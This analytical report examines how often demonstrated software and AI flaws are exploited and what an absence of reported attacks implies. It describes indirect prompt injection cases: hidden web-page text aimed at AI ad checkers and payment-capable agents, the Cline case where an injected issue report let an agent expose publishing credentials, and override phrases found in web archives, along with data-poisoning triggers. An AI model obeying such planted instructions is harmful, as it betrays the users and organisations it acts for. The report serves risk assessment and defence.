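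People remember MD5 because spies eventually exploited it, so we can't infer from this case how often demonstrated flaws lead to attacks. The demonstration also persuaded Microsoft and others to close most of the openings for attack. If Microsoft had found and closed the last one, there might have been no known exploitation of MD5 because of the repairs, even though the attack worked.

By the end of 2011, three years had passed without any public sign of Flame's attack. An analyst who started with a prior of 30 per cent and assumed perfect detection and a three-year F of about 85 per cent, based roughly on VulnCheck's figures, would have lowered the estimate to 6 per cent. With the same prior and F, an analyst who expected only one in ten such spying operations to come to light would have lowered it to 28 per cent.

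## How often demonstrated flaws are exploited, and why attackers pass most of them by

The earlier examples started from invented estimates of 20 or 30 per cent, but the recorded rate of exploitation for ordinary software flaws is nearer 1 per cent. That low rate is the best reason to think that a flaw with no known exploitation is usually low risk.

### What the counts show

VulnCheck's yearly review of exploitation (2026) confirmed attacks on 1 per cent of the flaws published in 2025. An analyst who starts from that figure hardly needs a lack of reports for reassurance, because the estimate would stay at 1 per cent even if attacks could never be detected. An analyst who starts from 30 per cent would still estimate 5 per cent after four years without a report, even if detection were perfect.

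Flaws found with the help of AI have a similar record so far. Garrity identified 1,061 of them, and attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent. Glasswing, Anthropic's project for finding flaws with its Claude models, had led to 126 published CVEs, of which attackers had exploited one.

Garrity compares the 1.3 per cent exploitation rate for AI-found flaws with the 1.4 per cent ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws in the first half of 2026, but that ratio includes exploited flaws published in earlier years. Judging by the delays he reports, perhaps 200 to 300 of the 495 newly exploited flaws were published in the same half-year, along with roughly 35,000 others. That would be a rate of 0.6 to 0.9 per cent, so attackers may have exploited AI-found flaws slightly more often than the rest. Fourteen exploited AI-found flaws are too few to be sure, because they are consistent with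 any true rate from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. Attackers also had little time to exploit these flaws. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that the big AI bug-hunting projects started only in April and May.

The security firm Expel gives a higher figure, 4.2 per cent, for flaws in AI products themselves. Expel tracks more than 1,250 such flaws, but it based the percentage on 33 with "exploit evidence" among about 770 in ten products. That evidence includes proofs of concept, news stories and high EPSS scores, which are forecasts of exploitation. One of the 33, a flaw in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has an EPSS score below 1 per cent. The total also seems to depend on the article's layout, which lists the top six flaws for Langflow and the top three for each of the other nine products. A fourth exploited flaw in any of those nine would not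 have changed the count.

Nine of Expel's 33 flaws are on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which would make the rate 1.2 per cent, though one of the nine is actually a flaw in Trivy, a security scanner. CISA's list is too narrow to give the true figure. VulnCheck added 28 exploited flaws in AI products to its own catalogue in the first half of 2026 alone. If all 28 were among Expel's 1,250, the rate would be 2.2 per cent.

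| Group of flaws | Number in group | Number exploited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with AI (Garrity) | 1,061 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Found by Anthropic's project (Garrity) | 126 | 1 | 0.8% |
| In ten AI products, any "exploit evidence" (Expel) | 770 | 33 | 4.3% |
| In ten AI products, on CISA's list (Expel) | 770 | 9 | 1.2% |

The exploitation rate can fall because more flaws are published, even if attackers are just as active. *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the US vulnerability database logged 45,207 flaws by 27 July, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025. Software makers found and fixed many of these themselves. Oracle's July update repaired 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 a year earlier. If a company publishes 1,000 flaws that it has already fixed, the exploitation rate drops, but a customer who has not installed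 last year's updates is no safer.

### Why a working attack may not pay

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why so few people come to harm online when so many ignore security advice. They answer that an attack on a large number of people has to make money on average. A criminal who could rob a few of them may still lose money on the whole attempt.

Their model can be written, with simpler symbols, as:

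expected profit = (1 − s) × (q₁G₁ + q₂G₂ + … + qₙGₙ) − C

Here q₁ is the chance that the attack works on the first user and G₁ is what the criminal would gain from that user, and so on for all n users. C is the cost of attacking all n users, and s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud after the attack has worked.

Their main example is a bank password that is the name of the customer's dog. Suppose 1 per cent of customers have such a password, and software can find the dog's name for 1 per cent of customers and the bank username for 1 per cent. If these are independent, the attack opens one account in a million. If that account holds $100, an attack on a million people brings in $100, and the criminal has to pay for a million searches. If 100 criminals try the same trick, they all get into the same account, and each can expect about $1.

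The customer with the weak password escapes attack because too few others made the same mistake. Florêncio and Herley conclude that how common a weakness is matters at least as much as how serious it is. They also describe a demonstrated flaw that criminals had little reason to use. Researchers had shown how to make a European card terminal accept a card without the correct PIN, but a thief could get the same money with less effort by using an American card, which European shops accepted without a PIN.

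The argument also applies to indirect prompt injection. An email with hidden instructions costs almost nothing to send, but many recipients will have no AI assistant, an assistant that ignores the instructions, or nothing in their mailbox that anyone would buy. An attacker who does steal files still has to sort through them and turn them into money. Researchers don't face these problems in a demonstration because they already know which assistant they are attacking and where they put the secret.

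Industrial control systems are the computers that run factories and power plants. Security researchers had warned for nearly a decade about attacks on the ones that anyone could reach over the internet. *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) tracked more than 10,000 of these devices and found that the predicted attacks had not materialised, even though the number of vulnerable devices kept growing. An attacker who gains control of such a machine may have no good way to make money from it.

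These explanations apply best to criminals who attack strangers in bulk. Florêncio and Herley exclude spies, vandals, and anyone with a grudge against a particular victim. They also studied consumers, whose accounts are usually worth much less than a company's files. An attacker who wants one company's secrets does not care whether the same attack would lose money against other targets.

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks that take about the same effort however many people they reach from attacks that take work for every victim. An attacker using the second kind reaches far fewer people, so each victim must be worth more than average, and the attacker must be able to identify these victims in advance. This is easier with companies than with individuals, because anyone can look up a bank or a drug maker.

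### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Criminals also need a reason to replace an attack that still works. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, assume that building a new exploit is expensive but running an existing one costs little. A criminal then keeps the old exploit until so many owners have patched their machines that it no longer pays. In their model, the attacker puts off building a new exploit when:

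C / (r × N) > [δ / (λ + δ)] × Δθ

C is the cost of building the exploit, r is the revenue per compromised machine, and N is the number of machines. Δθ is the extra share of machines that the new exploit would reach. Owners patch at a rate λ, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later.

If an attacker already exploits one flaw in a version of a program, exploiting a second flaw in that version gives access to no new machines. Δθ is therefore zero, and the attacker has no reason to pay even a small amount for the second exploit. Most flaws in that version would then go unused, even if each could be exploited.

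Allodi and colleagues tested this on attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software, covering up to three years for each computer. They checked whether the second of two attacks on similar machines used the same flaw as the first. In every type of software they studied, repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common. Even when two attacks came 1,000 days apart, both used the same exploit in about 20 per cent of cases.

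The model allows for attackers using two flaws in the same version when the second exploit takes almost no work to make. This happened with Internet Explorer 7, where the exploit for one flaw was little more than a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, with different variable names.

The results are weaker for server software, where attacks on a second flaw in the same version were about as common as attacks on a different version. The statistical model explains only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce much the same pattern, though they doubt this because several sellers compete in the underground markets. Symantec's software could record only attacks it recognised, and the data date from 2013 or earlier. The study is good evidence that mass attackers reuse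 exploits that work, but it provides little evidence about how spies behave.

A demonstrated flaw can go unused even if it isn't hard to exploit, because attackers can still use an older one. That protection depends on the older flaw staying unpatched, which an analyst may not be tracking. If owners patch it, attackers have a reason to look for another flaw, and a published demonstration saves them some of the work.

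### Exploits too valuable to use often

A flaw with no known attacks can also be one that somebody values highly. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* lists prices offered by the exploit buyer Crowdfense, including up to $7 million for a set of exploits that together take over an iPhone. Such an exploit loses most of its value once Apple learns of it and repairs the flaws. Suppose each use carries a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a figure invented for illustration. Each use of a $7 million exploit would then cost its owner about $70,000 on average, so using it on a victim worth $10,000 would lose money. An intelligence service might save it for a more valuable target, such as a foreign minister.

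If the service uses the exploit five times, there is about a 5 per cent chance that anyone finds out. The lack of reports therefore barely lowers the probability that such an exploit is in use. It does suggest that few people have been harmed, because the exploit would probably have been discovered by now if the service had used it on thousands of phones. That should reassure an ordinary company somewhat, but not the foreign minister, who could be one of the few targets.

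Criminals hold secret exploits as well. VulnCheck found that 56.4 per cent of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks were discovered because attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days. In January 2026, about a third of the ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit, so anyone looking only for published attack code would have missed them.

An attacker has less reason to hold back a prompt injection if changing a few words makes it work again after the supplier blocks it. But EchoLeak combined several weaknesses and took months to find, so a spy who had found it first would have had good reason to use it sparingly.

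### Whether 1 per cent is the right starting point

The 1 per cent counts only flaws whose exploitation somebody noticed and reported. Poor detection therefore makes the absence of reports less informative and also makes this base rate too low. If the public learns of only half of all exploited flaws, a known rate of 1 per cent means a true rate of 2 per cent.

The table shows both effects for known rates of 1 and 4 per cent, giving the true rate and the chance that attackers have already used a flaw with no known exploitation.

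| Share of exploited flaws that become known | True rate if 1% are known | Chance of past use despite no reports | True rate if 4% are known | Chance of past use despite no reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% | 8% | 4% |
| 20% | 5% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 40% | 38% |

The top two rows are the most plausible for widely used server software, so the reassuring argument holds there. It is much weaker for AI assistants, because attacks on them are much harder to detect. An analyst who applies the 1 per cent figure from server software to an assistant wrongly assumes that attacks on both are equally likely to be detected.

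The columns for 4 per cent are there because flaws with a public demonstration differ from the average flaw. VulnCheck counted exploit code for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025. It added 884 exploited flaws to its catalogue that year, and about 420 of them (47.7 per cent) had 2025 CVE numbers. Even if all 420 had public exploit code, attackers would have exploited only 4 per cent of those 10,480 flaws.

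The real figure was probably lower than 4 per cent. If a third of the 420 had no public exploit, as with the ransomware flaws, the rate would be about 2.7 per cent for flaws with exploit code and 0.4 per cent for the rest. That sevenfold difference rests on a guess about the missing third. The 4 per cent ceiling also applies to flaws with any exploit code, whether or not the code works. VulnCheck warns that AI wrote much of the new code and that some of it does not work. If half of the 10,480 flaws had only useless code and attackers ignored them, the ceiling for flaws with a working demonstration would be 8 per cent.

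The difference also does not show that publishing a demonstration causes attacks. Researchers may write exploit code because criminals are already using a flaw, or because the flaw is in popular software that would have attracted criminals anyway. Ransbotham and Mitra found that immediate public disclosure limited the volume of attacks on a flaw because it made security firms more vigilant. They thought it might increase attacks on organisations without such a firm to protect them.

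Even the rate at which demonstrated flaws are exploited may be the wrong comparison for prompt injection. A CVE usually describes one mistake, which a patch removes, but blocking one prompt injection leaves others open. Prompt injection is more like a whole type of mistake in ordinary software, such as failing to check database queries. Attackers have nearly always ended up exploiting the types that are common and easy to use.

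Suppose researchers demonstrate 50 different prompt injections, and attackers have a 4 per cent chance of using each one. If the chances are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that attackers will use at least one. An analyst would therefore be wrong to conclude that nobody will exploit prompt injection, even though each of the 50 is unlikely to be exploited.

The best comparison depends on the decision. Microsoft, deciding how urgently to repair one attack route through Copilot, can start from the rate at which single demonstrated flaws are exploited and adjust it for how many customers are exposed. A government that wants to know whether criminals will take up prompt injection should start from how often whole types of weakness have been exploited. A company deciding whether to connect an assistant to its mailbox needs an estimate between the two, because an attacker could use any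 route into that assistant but might never choose that company.

Expel's figures for AI products help show how often attackers exploit them as server software, but not how often someone will trick a model with text. Expel traces all six of the Langflow flaws it covers to the same failure. The software ran code or a workflow without properly checking who was asking, which a conventional patch can fix.

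Attackers' preference for common weaknesses can also make a flaw in an AI system more likely to be exploited. Few people choose their dog's name as a password, but thousands of companies may use the same model behind their assistants. If one hidden instruction works on all of them, the attacker can write it once and use it against every company. If each assistant has different tools and permissions, the attacker may have to rewrite the instruction for each one, which makes the attack less attractive.

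### What cheaper attacks change

Both economic arguments assume that attacks are expensive enough to deter attackers. Allodi and colleagues note that if the cost of building an exploit falls to zero, their model allows for the "all-powerful" attacker of older security theory, who eventually exploits every available flaw.

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a test of how much of an attacker's work AI can now do. The test used a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. The median cost was $168. Earlier in the year, the first model to complete a simpler 32-step network attack had succeeded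 in only three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute, which estimated that it would take a person 20 hours.

Suppose a specialist charges $10,000 to attack one company and succeeds 2 per cent of the time. To break even, the attacker must make an average of $500,000 from each successful attack. If an AI agent succeeds just as often for $168, the only real figure in this example, the break-even amount falls to $8,400. Companies that weren't worth a specialist's fee would then be worth attacking, and the attacker would no longer have to know in advance which ones are valuable. Vauda likewise argues that the attacker's problem changes from choosing targets to making enough attempts.

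The test does not show that criminals can already do this for $168, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A criminal would also have to launder money or sell the stolen data, and cheaper computing does little to reduce those costs. Even if the real cost were ten times as high, though, it would still be far below the specialist's $10,000.

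The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools searched more exhaustively than people do and cost little to run, but the weaknesses they exploited were all familiar. The NCSC thought standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

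Garrity found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication held steady in early 2026, which seems to point the other way. This is partly because his data end in June, while the NCSC dates the rise from September. The two also counted different things. If 90 gangs join ten that are already using the same 50 old flaws, there are ten times as many attackers but no new entries in a catalogue of exploited flaws.

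That is roughly what we would expect at first under the work-averse model. AI makes it easier to build new exploits, but it also makes it easier to use old ones against more companies, and attackers don't need new flaws while the old ones are still profitable. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. However, Google had reported strong growth in exploitation at the end of September.

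A steady rate of exploitation for new flaws therefore suggests that attackers still have easier options, and is only weak evidence that cheaper attacks have made little difference. If companies respond to the current wave of attacks by fixing their old weaknesses, attackers will have more reason to try demonstrated flaws they have so far ignored, including flaws in AI assistants.

Experts still disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Garrity expects that giving defenders better models will mainly help them strengthen software before attackers find the flaws. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable. Each could be right about some organisations. A software maker that can test and repair its own code may be safer, while a small firm that installs updates months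 late faces attackers who need less time and money.

For now, the new tools may make the absence of known attacks more informative. The NCSC describes them as easy to detect, so a company with good monitoring that has seen no sign of them has some reason to think nobody has used them against it. The NCSC also warns that future tools may be designed for stealth, and seeing no sign of those would be weaker evidence.

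Attackers may also become interested in a target because it has become more valuable, even if it is no easier or cheaper to attack. Garrity notes that companies are giving AI products more access to sensitive information and important systems. A thief would gain very little from an assistant that can only summarise a calendar, but might find it worth weeks of work to attack the same assistant once it has access to contracts and payments.

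## What happened to AI flaws first shown by researchers

Researchers have published attacks on AI systems for more than a decade, so we can check what attackers later did with them. If a lack of known attacks is good evidence of low risk, most of the flaws with no known attacks in 2023 should have stayed fairly harmless. Real attacks using many of them would suggest that it is poor evidence.

### The record in September 2022

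In July 2022, university centres at Georgetown and Stanford brought together security specialists, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials to discuss flaws in AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports their conclusions. By the time they met, researchers had fooled image classifiers with changes too small for people to see, spoiled models by tampering with their training data, and reconstructed private data that models had learned from.

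Known attacks were much rarer. By September 2022, MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had catalogued 15 attacks on AI systems, but only one looked like a real attack of a kind that researchers studied. In that attack, in 2016, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post abuse. The AI Incident Database had one other clear case, in which people manipulated the image-search results for "Jewish baby stroller". The US National Vulnerability Database had one entry about a flaw in a machine-learning model, which was part of a spam filter.

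Musser and colleagues thought MITRE's list was probably "a severe undercount", because companies didn't want publicity for attacks on their models and many security teams lacked the expertise to recognise such attacks. Several people at the workshop said that AI flaws attract so much attention that a company may prefer not to look for them.

The count of one also depends on a narrow definition of an attack on AI. Spammers had been evading automatic filters for decades, and others had been manipulating recommendation systems for as long. Musser and colleagues regard attacks on modern AI as more elaborate versions of these. By that standard, malicious attacks on machine learning were already routine in 2022, but attackers were not using the methods in research papers.

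The workshop participants expected attacks to become more frequent, and to be most common where beating a model would bring money or a strategic advantage. They also expected the problem to stay mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had succeeded. A year without known attacks cannot count against this last prediction, which is the weakness Herley criticised.

### How prompt injection reached the web

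People were publicly demonstrating prompt injection in September 2022, the same month as those counts. The direct form, in which users type the instructions themselves, became popular almost immediately. ChatGPT came out in November, and Musser and colleagues note that users quickly began collaborating on prompts that made it ignore its safety guidelines. They could see within seconds whether a prompt had worked.

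The indirect form, which researchers demonstrated in 2023, spread more slowly. Whoever writes the instructions has to wait for somebody else's AI system to read them and may never find out whether it followed them. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes most earlier real cases as minor. Job applicants had hidden "hire me" instructions in their CVs, academics had hidden requests for favourable reviews in their papers, and some website owners had told AI systems to stop copying their pages.

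In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a clearly malicious case. A web page was selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page told any AI system checking the advertisement that it had already been approved. Unit 42 believed this was the first reported attempt of its kind, but knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled an ad checker in actual use.

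CISA counts a failed attempt as exploitation, so by its rule indirect prompt injection had known exploitation by the end of 2025 at the latest, nearly three years after the first demonstrations. But a page can also count as "known exploitation" under this rule even if no AI system ever followed its instructions.

Unit 42 wrote that attackers were "actively" weaponising the method. It rates each case by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can rarely see which attempts succeed. A page containing instructions for an AI agent to delete a company's data therefore gets the highest rating even if every agent ignores them. The rating can help someone decide what an agent should never have permission to do, but the number of "critical" cases doesn't show how many victims there were.

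### Two searches of the public web

In April 2026 Google reported a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Google first looked for familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to check whether the text seemed out of place on the page, and people then reviewed the results.

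Many of the remaining cases were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Others were attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. One site tried to send AI systems to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of instructions aimed at stealing data and several that would delete a user's files, but most looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

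The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. At that rate the number would triple in a year, but one three-month comparison is weak evidence that the growth will continue.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted instructions injected into web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 suspicious phrases, and added results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines. After checking more than 31,000 matches, they confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the instructions. The table shows what the instructions seemed to be for. Some had more than one purpose, so the rows add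 up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

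Injected instructions appeared on about one page in 124,000 in the web archive, although Khodayari and colleagues call them "widespread". Most of the disruptive instructions, which they class as offensive, were orders to produce nonsense, such as random numbers, and were aimed largely at programs that copy websites. Site operators were responsible for about four in five of the instructions in the archive. Many were probably trying to protect their own pages, so their instructions are poor evidence of criminal interest. The 13 attempts to extract secrets are closer to what researchers had warned about, but they make up less than one in a thousand of the instructions.

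Both searches were much better at finding careless attackers than careful ones. They relied on known phrases, so they would miss an attacker who used new wording. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they would also miss many instructions in other languages, and pages that show the instructions only to AI visitors. The attacks they found showed little skill partly because of this search method. Google found little use of researchers' published prompts, which is stronger evidence because their wording was public. Neither search could cover private email, the route EchoLeak used.

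### Planted text and successful attacks

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions they had found still worked. They chose 100, gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the hidden instructions in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate reached 8 per cent for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden. For closed commercial models, it was 0.6 per cent across all formats.

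The 8 per cent comes from a test in which the models only had to summarise a page, and obeying a hidden instruction could mean something as harmless as answering in German. It is therefore not the rate at which attackers can hijack AI agents. A real agent may have extra safeguards that lower the rate, but most of the test instructions came from pranksters and site owners, and a criminal who tested several versions first would probably succeed more often. In six runs the model warned about the hidden instruction and then followed it, so a warning does not prove that an attack failed.

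The security firm Zscaler found text with a clearer criminal purpose. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site posing as software documentation, where hidden text told AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler linked the site to ten collections of code, each pointing to a similar trap. It then built its own agent that could make payments with no spending limit and tested it with 26 models, four of which paid.

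Zscaler also found a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text calling it the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when also given the real site. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake when given it alongside other pages, and a different model did when given the fake alone.

The sites were real, but the "measurable real-world impact" Zscaler describes was on its own test agent, which had no real money. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier frauds. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not have proved that an AI agent was the victim.

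Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to set such traps. There is good evidence that people are planting malicious text and that some models follow it in tests. Evidence that planted text has caused losses is much harder to find, though few victims would notice such an attack.

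### The Cline case

At least one prompt injection led to an unauthorised change in Cline, an AI coding assistant with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on the project's public page. The agent could run commands, so an outsider could post a report with instructions that gave them a way to reach the credentials used to publish Cline's software.

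In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes finding the flaw and trying to get it fixed. He reported it privately on 1 January and followed up three times, but received only a ticket number. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Michael Bargury later reconstructed what an outsider had done in the meantime. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) covers the repair and its failure.

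| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw privately | Nothing |
| 28 January | An unknown outsider uses the method on Cline's real project | Nothing |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's release process fails in a way that suggests tampering | Nothing |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes but leaves one exposed credential working | The flaw, and signs that someone may have used it |
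| 17 February | Someone uses that credential to publish an altered version of Cline | An attack had succeeded |
| 19 February | Bargury publishes his reconstruction | The outsider had started before the flaw was public |

An outsider began using the flaw 12 days before publication. On 8 February, after 11 days of use, there was still no known exploitation. Counting from publication to the altered release would wrongly suggest a delay of eight days. Bargury could establish when the use began only because a public archive had kept a copy of the outsider's report after its deletion. No such archive exists for the messages that a company's email assistant reads.

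Detection was much faster once the attack involved ordinary software. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes an account from the security firm StepSecurity, whose monitoring flagged the altered release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. The injected instruction had gone unreported for nearly two weeks. Khan, not Cline, first noticed signs of tampering. He had been checking the project's public records in case somebody tried the attack.

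Cline's own search gave false reassurance. On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to have working credentials, and he passed it on. The next day Cline told him that it had revoked every credential and that an audit of past releases had found nothing unauthorised. In fact, Cline had deleted the wrong credential. The audit was right about the releases, but it could not show whether anyone had stolen a credential and was waiting to use it.

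The altered version was available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent program, without asking the user. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline says that the release contained no malicious code, that nobody took user data, and that OpenClaw posed no security risk. The last claim is too generous, because Garrity lists OpenClaw among the AI products whose flaws attackers exploited in the first half of 2026. Installing it therefore put users at risk of attack without their consent. There is no sign that anyone exploited these installations.

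Nobody has publicly established who was responsible, and the AI Incident Database refers to an "unknown actor". Khan says that he tested only on a copy of the project and that the outsider's account was not his. His copy was public at the time, and Bargury concludes that the outsider found the method there. Bargury thinks this person was probably a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. The same account had targeted a test project that another company had set up for bug-bounty hunters, and the altered release did little damage. Khan only presumes that the person behind the release exploited the same flaw.

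If exploitation requires malice, whether this case counts depends on the motive. CISA does not count security research as exploitation, but publishing altered software to thousands of strangers goes well beyond what researchers normally do. The motive matters less for a risk estimate than it would in court, because the same access would have let a thief publish something far worse. The case is weaker evidence that criminals find such flaws themselves, since this outsider seems to have copied a researcher's test.

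### Altered images

By 2014, researchers had shown that small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Eight years later, Musser and colleagues named no malicious use of these altered images, called adversarial examples, of the kind researchers study. Their count stops in September 2022, and the 2026 web searches looked only for text, so neither shows how often anyone has used altered images since.

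Attackers' lack of incentive probably explains most of the early absence of known attacks. Much of the research assumes that the attacker can change individual pixels in the image the classifier receives. Someone trying to avoid a face-recognition camera usually can't do that, but can wear sunglasses. The seller of the military glasses also had an easier option, and wrote a false approval in plain English to get past an AI ad checker, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

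Poor detection may partly explain the lack of known attacks. An altered image looks normal, and classifiers make mistakes on their own, so an investigator who finds one mislabelled picture has little reason to suspect an attack. Widespread use would be easier to spot, because it would raise the error rate or leave many similar images behind. Poor detection could therefore hide occasional targeted attacks, but it less convincingly explains the apparent absence of a large criminal trade.

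Lack of time is the weakest explanation for the absence of known attacks. Most software flaws that attackers ever exploit are known to have been exploited within two years of publication, and altered images had been public for far longer. But a new delay could begin if companies start to rely on image classifiers for decisions worth a lot of money. An agent that reads invoices or identity documents and then releases a payment would give criminals a motive that the classifiers of 2014 did not.

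### Poisoned training data

The two clear cases in the 2022 catalogues, Tay and the image search, both involved poisoned data, and in both anybody could see the result. Tay posted its abuse in public, and the search results appeared for everyone who typed the phrase. By contrast, a trigger phrase hidden in a model has no visible effect until an attacker uses it.

Poor detection is therefore a much better explanation here than for altered images. The catalogues would contain public vandalism and miss hidden sabotage even if both were equally common, though this does not show that hidden sabotage is common.

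Attackers also have less incentive to poison training data than to plant instructions in a web page. To poison the data, an attacker has to get documents into it, wait months for the developer to train a model, and hope that somebody uses the model for something worth attacking. Planting instructions is quicker, because an AI system may read them the same day. The fake DeBank site was meant to do much the same thing as data poisoning, which is to make a model treat false information as true, but it needed no access to training.

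Too little time may have passed for attacks through training data to come to light, and this explanation is harder to dismiss than it is for altered images. The idea is not new, since Musser and colleagues cite a 2017 demonstration in which researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model through its training data. But each attempt takes as long as a training cycle, and an attacker might then wait for the right moment to use the trigger. A spy who poisoned a data set in 2024 might still have had no reason to act by the end of 2026.

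| Possible reason for the silence | Altered images | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Little incentive | Strong, because easier methods exist | Moderate, because the attack is slow and hard to aim |
| Poor detection | Moderate for single attacks, weak for mass use | Strong for hidden triggers, weak for public vandalism |
| Too little time | Weak, except for new uses | Moderate, because each attempt takes months |

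These are judgements, not measurements, but they lead to different estimates of risk. If attackers have ignored altered images because they have better options, the absence of known attacks is evidence of low risk for as long as those options last. The absence of known poisoning is very weak evidence of low risk if nobody could have detected it.

### Attacks on the software around the models

The best-documented attacks on AI products have mostly not used these research methods. The main evidence is Garrity's list of 28 exploited flaws in AI products for early 2026. The products include Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer; LiteLLM, which passes requests to different models; and workflow builders such as n8n and Dify.

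Garrity does not sort the 28 by type, but many are probably ordinary software bugs. He says AI products are often easy targets for remote code execution (running one's own commands on someone else's machine), which attackers have wanted to do to every kind of server for decades. The credentials that intruders stole through LangFlow probably included logins for services such as OpenAI and Claude, and stealing them did not require manipulating a model.

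The single database entry from 2022 concerned the model inside a spam filter, whereas most of the 28 seem to concern the programs that surround a model, so comparing them doesn't show that attacks on models have risen sharply. The increase shows that AI products are now common enough, and hold enough of value, for intruders to attack them as they attack other software.

This matters when using the record to judge the researchers' warnings. In mid-2026, attackers were exploiting AI products, but few known cases involved deceiving a model. A company's owners should care about both kinds of flaw, but the 28 do little to support a forecast about altered images.

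### What a forecaster in 2023 should have concluded

Suppose a forecaster in April 2023 started with a 50 per cent chance that criminals would ever make real use of altered images, and the same for prompt injection. (The input probabilities in this example are invented.) For altered images, eight years had passed. If 90 per cent of eventual exploitation would have begun and had time to surface by then, and the detection probability was 0.5, the absence of known attacks should have lowered the estimate to 35 per cent. Prompt injection had been public for only about seven months. If only 40 per cent of eventual exploitation would have surfaced by then, and the detection probability was 0.2, the estimate should have fallen only to 48 per cent. The absence of known attacks was therefore much weaker evidence about prompt injection.

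The forecaster should also have noticed how little there was to attack. Most language models in early 2023 could only write text, so an attacker who took control of one gained very little. The flaw in Cline did not exist until the company gave an agent permission to run commands in December 2025, and an outsider was exploiting it 38 days later. The absence of known attacks in earlier years was almost no evidence about how long the flaw would go unexploited.

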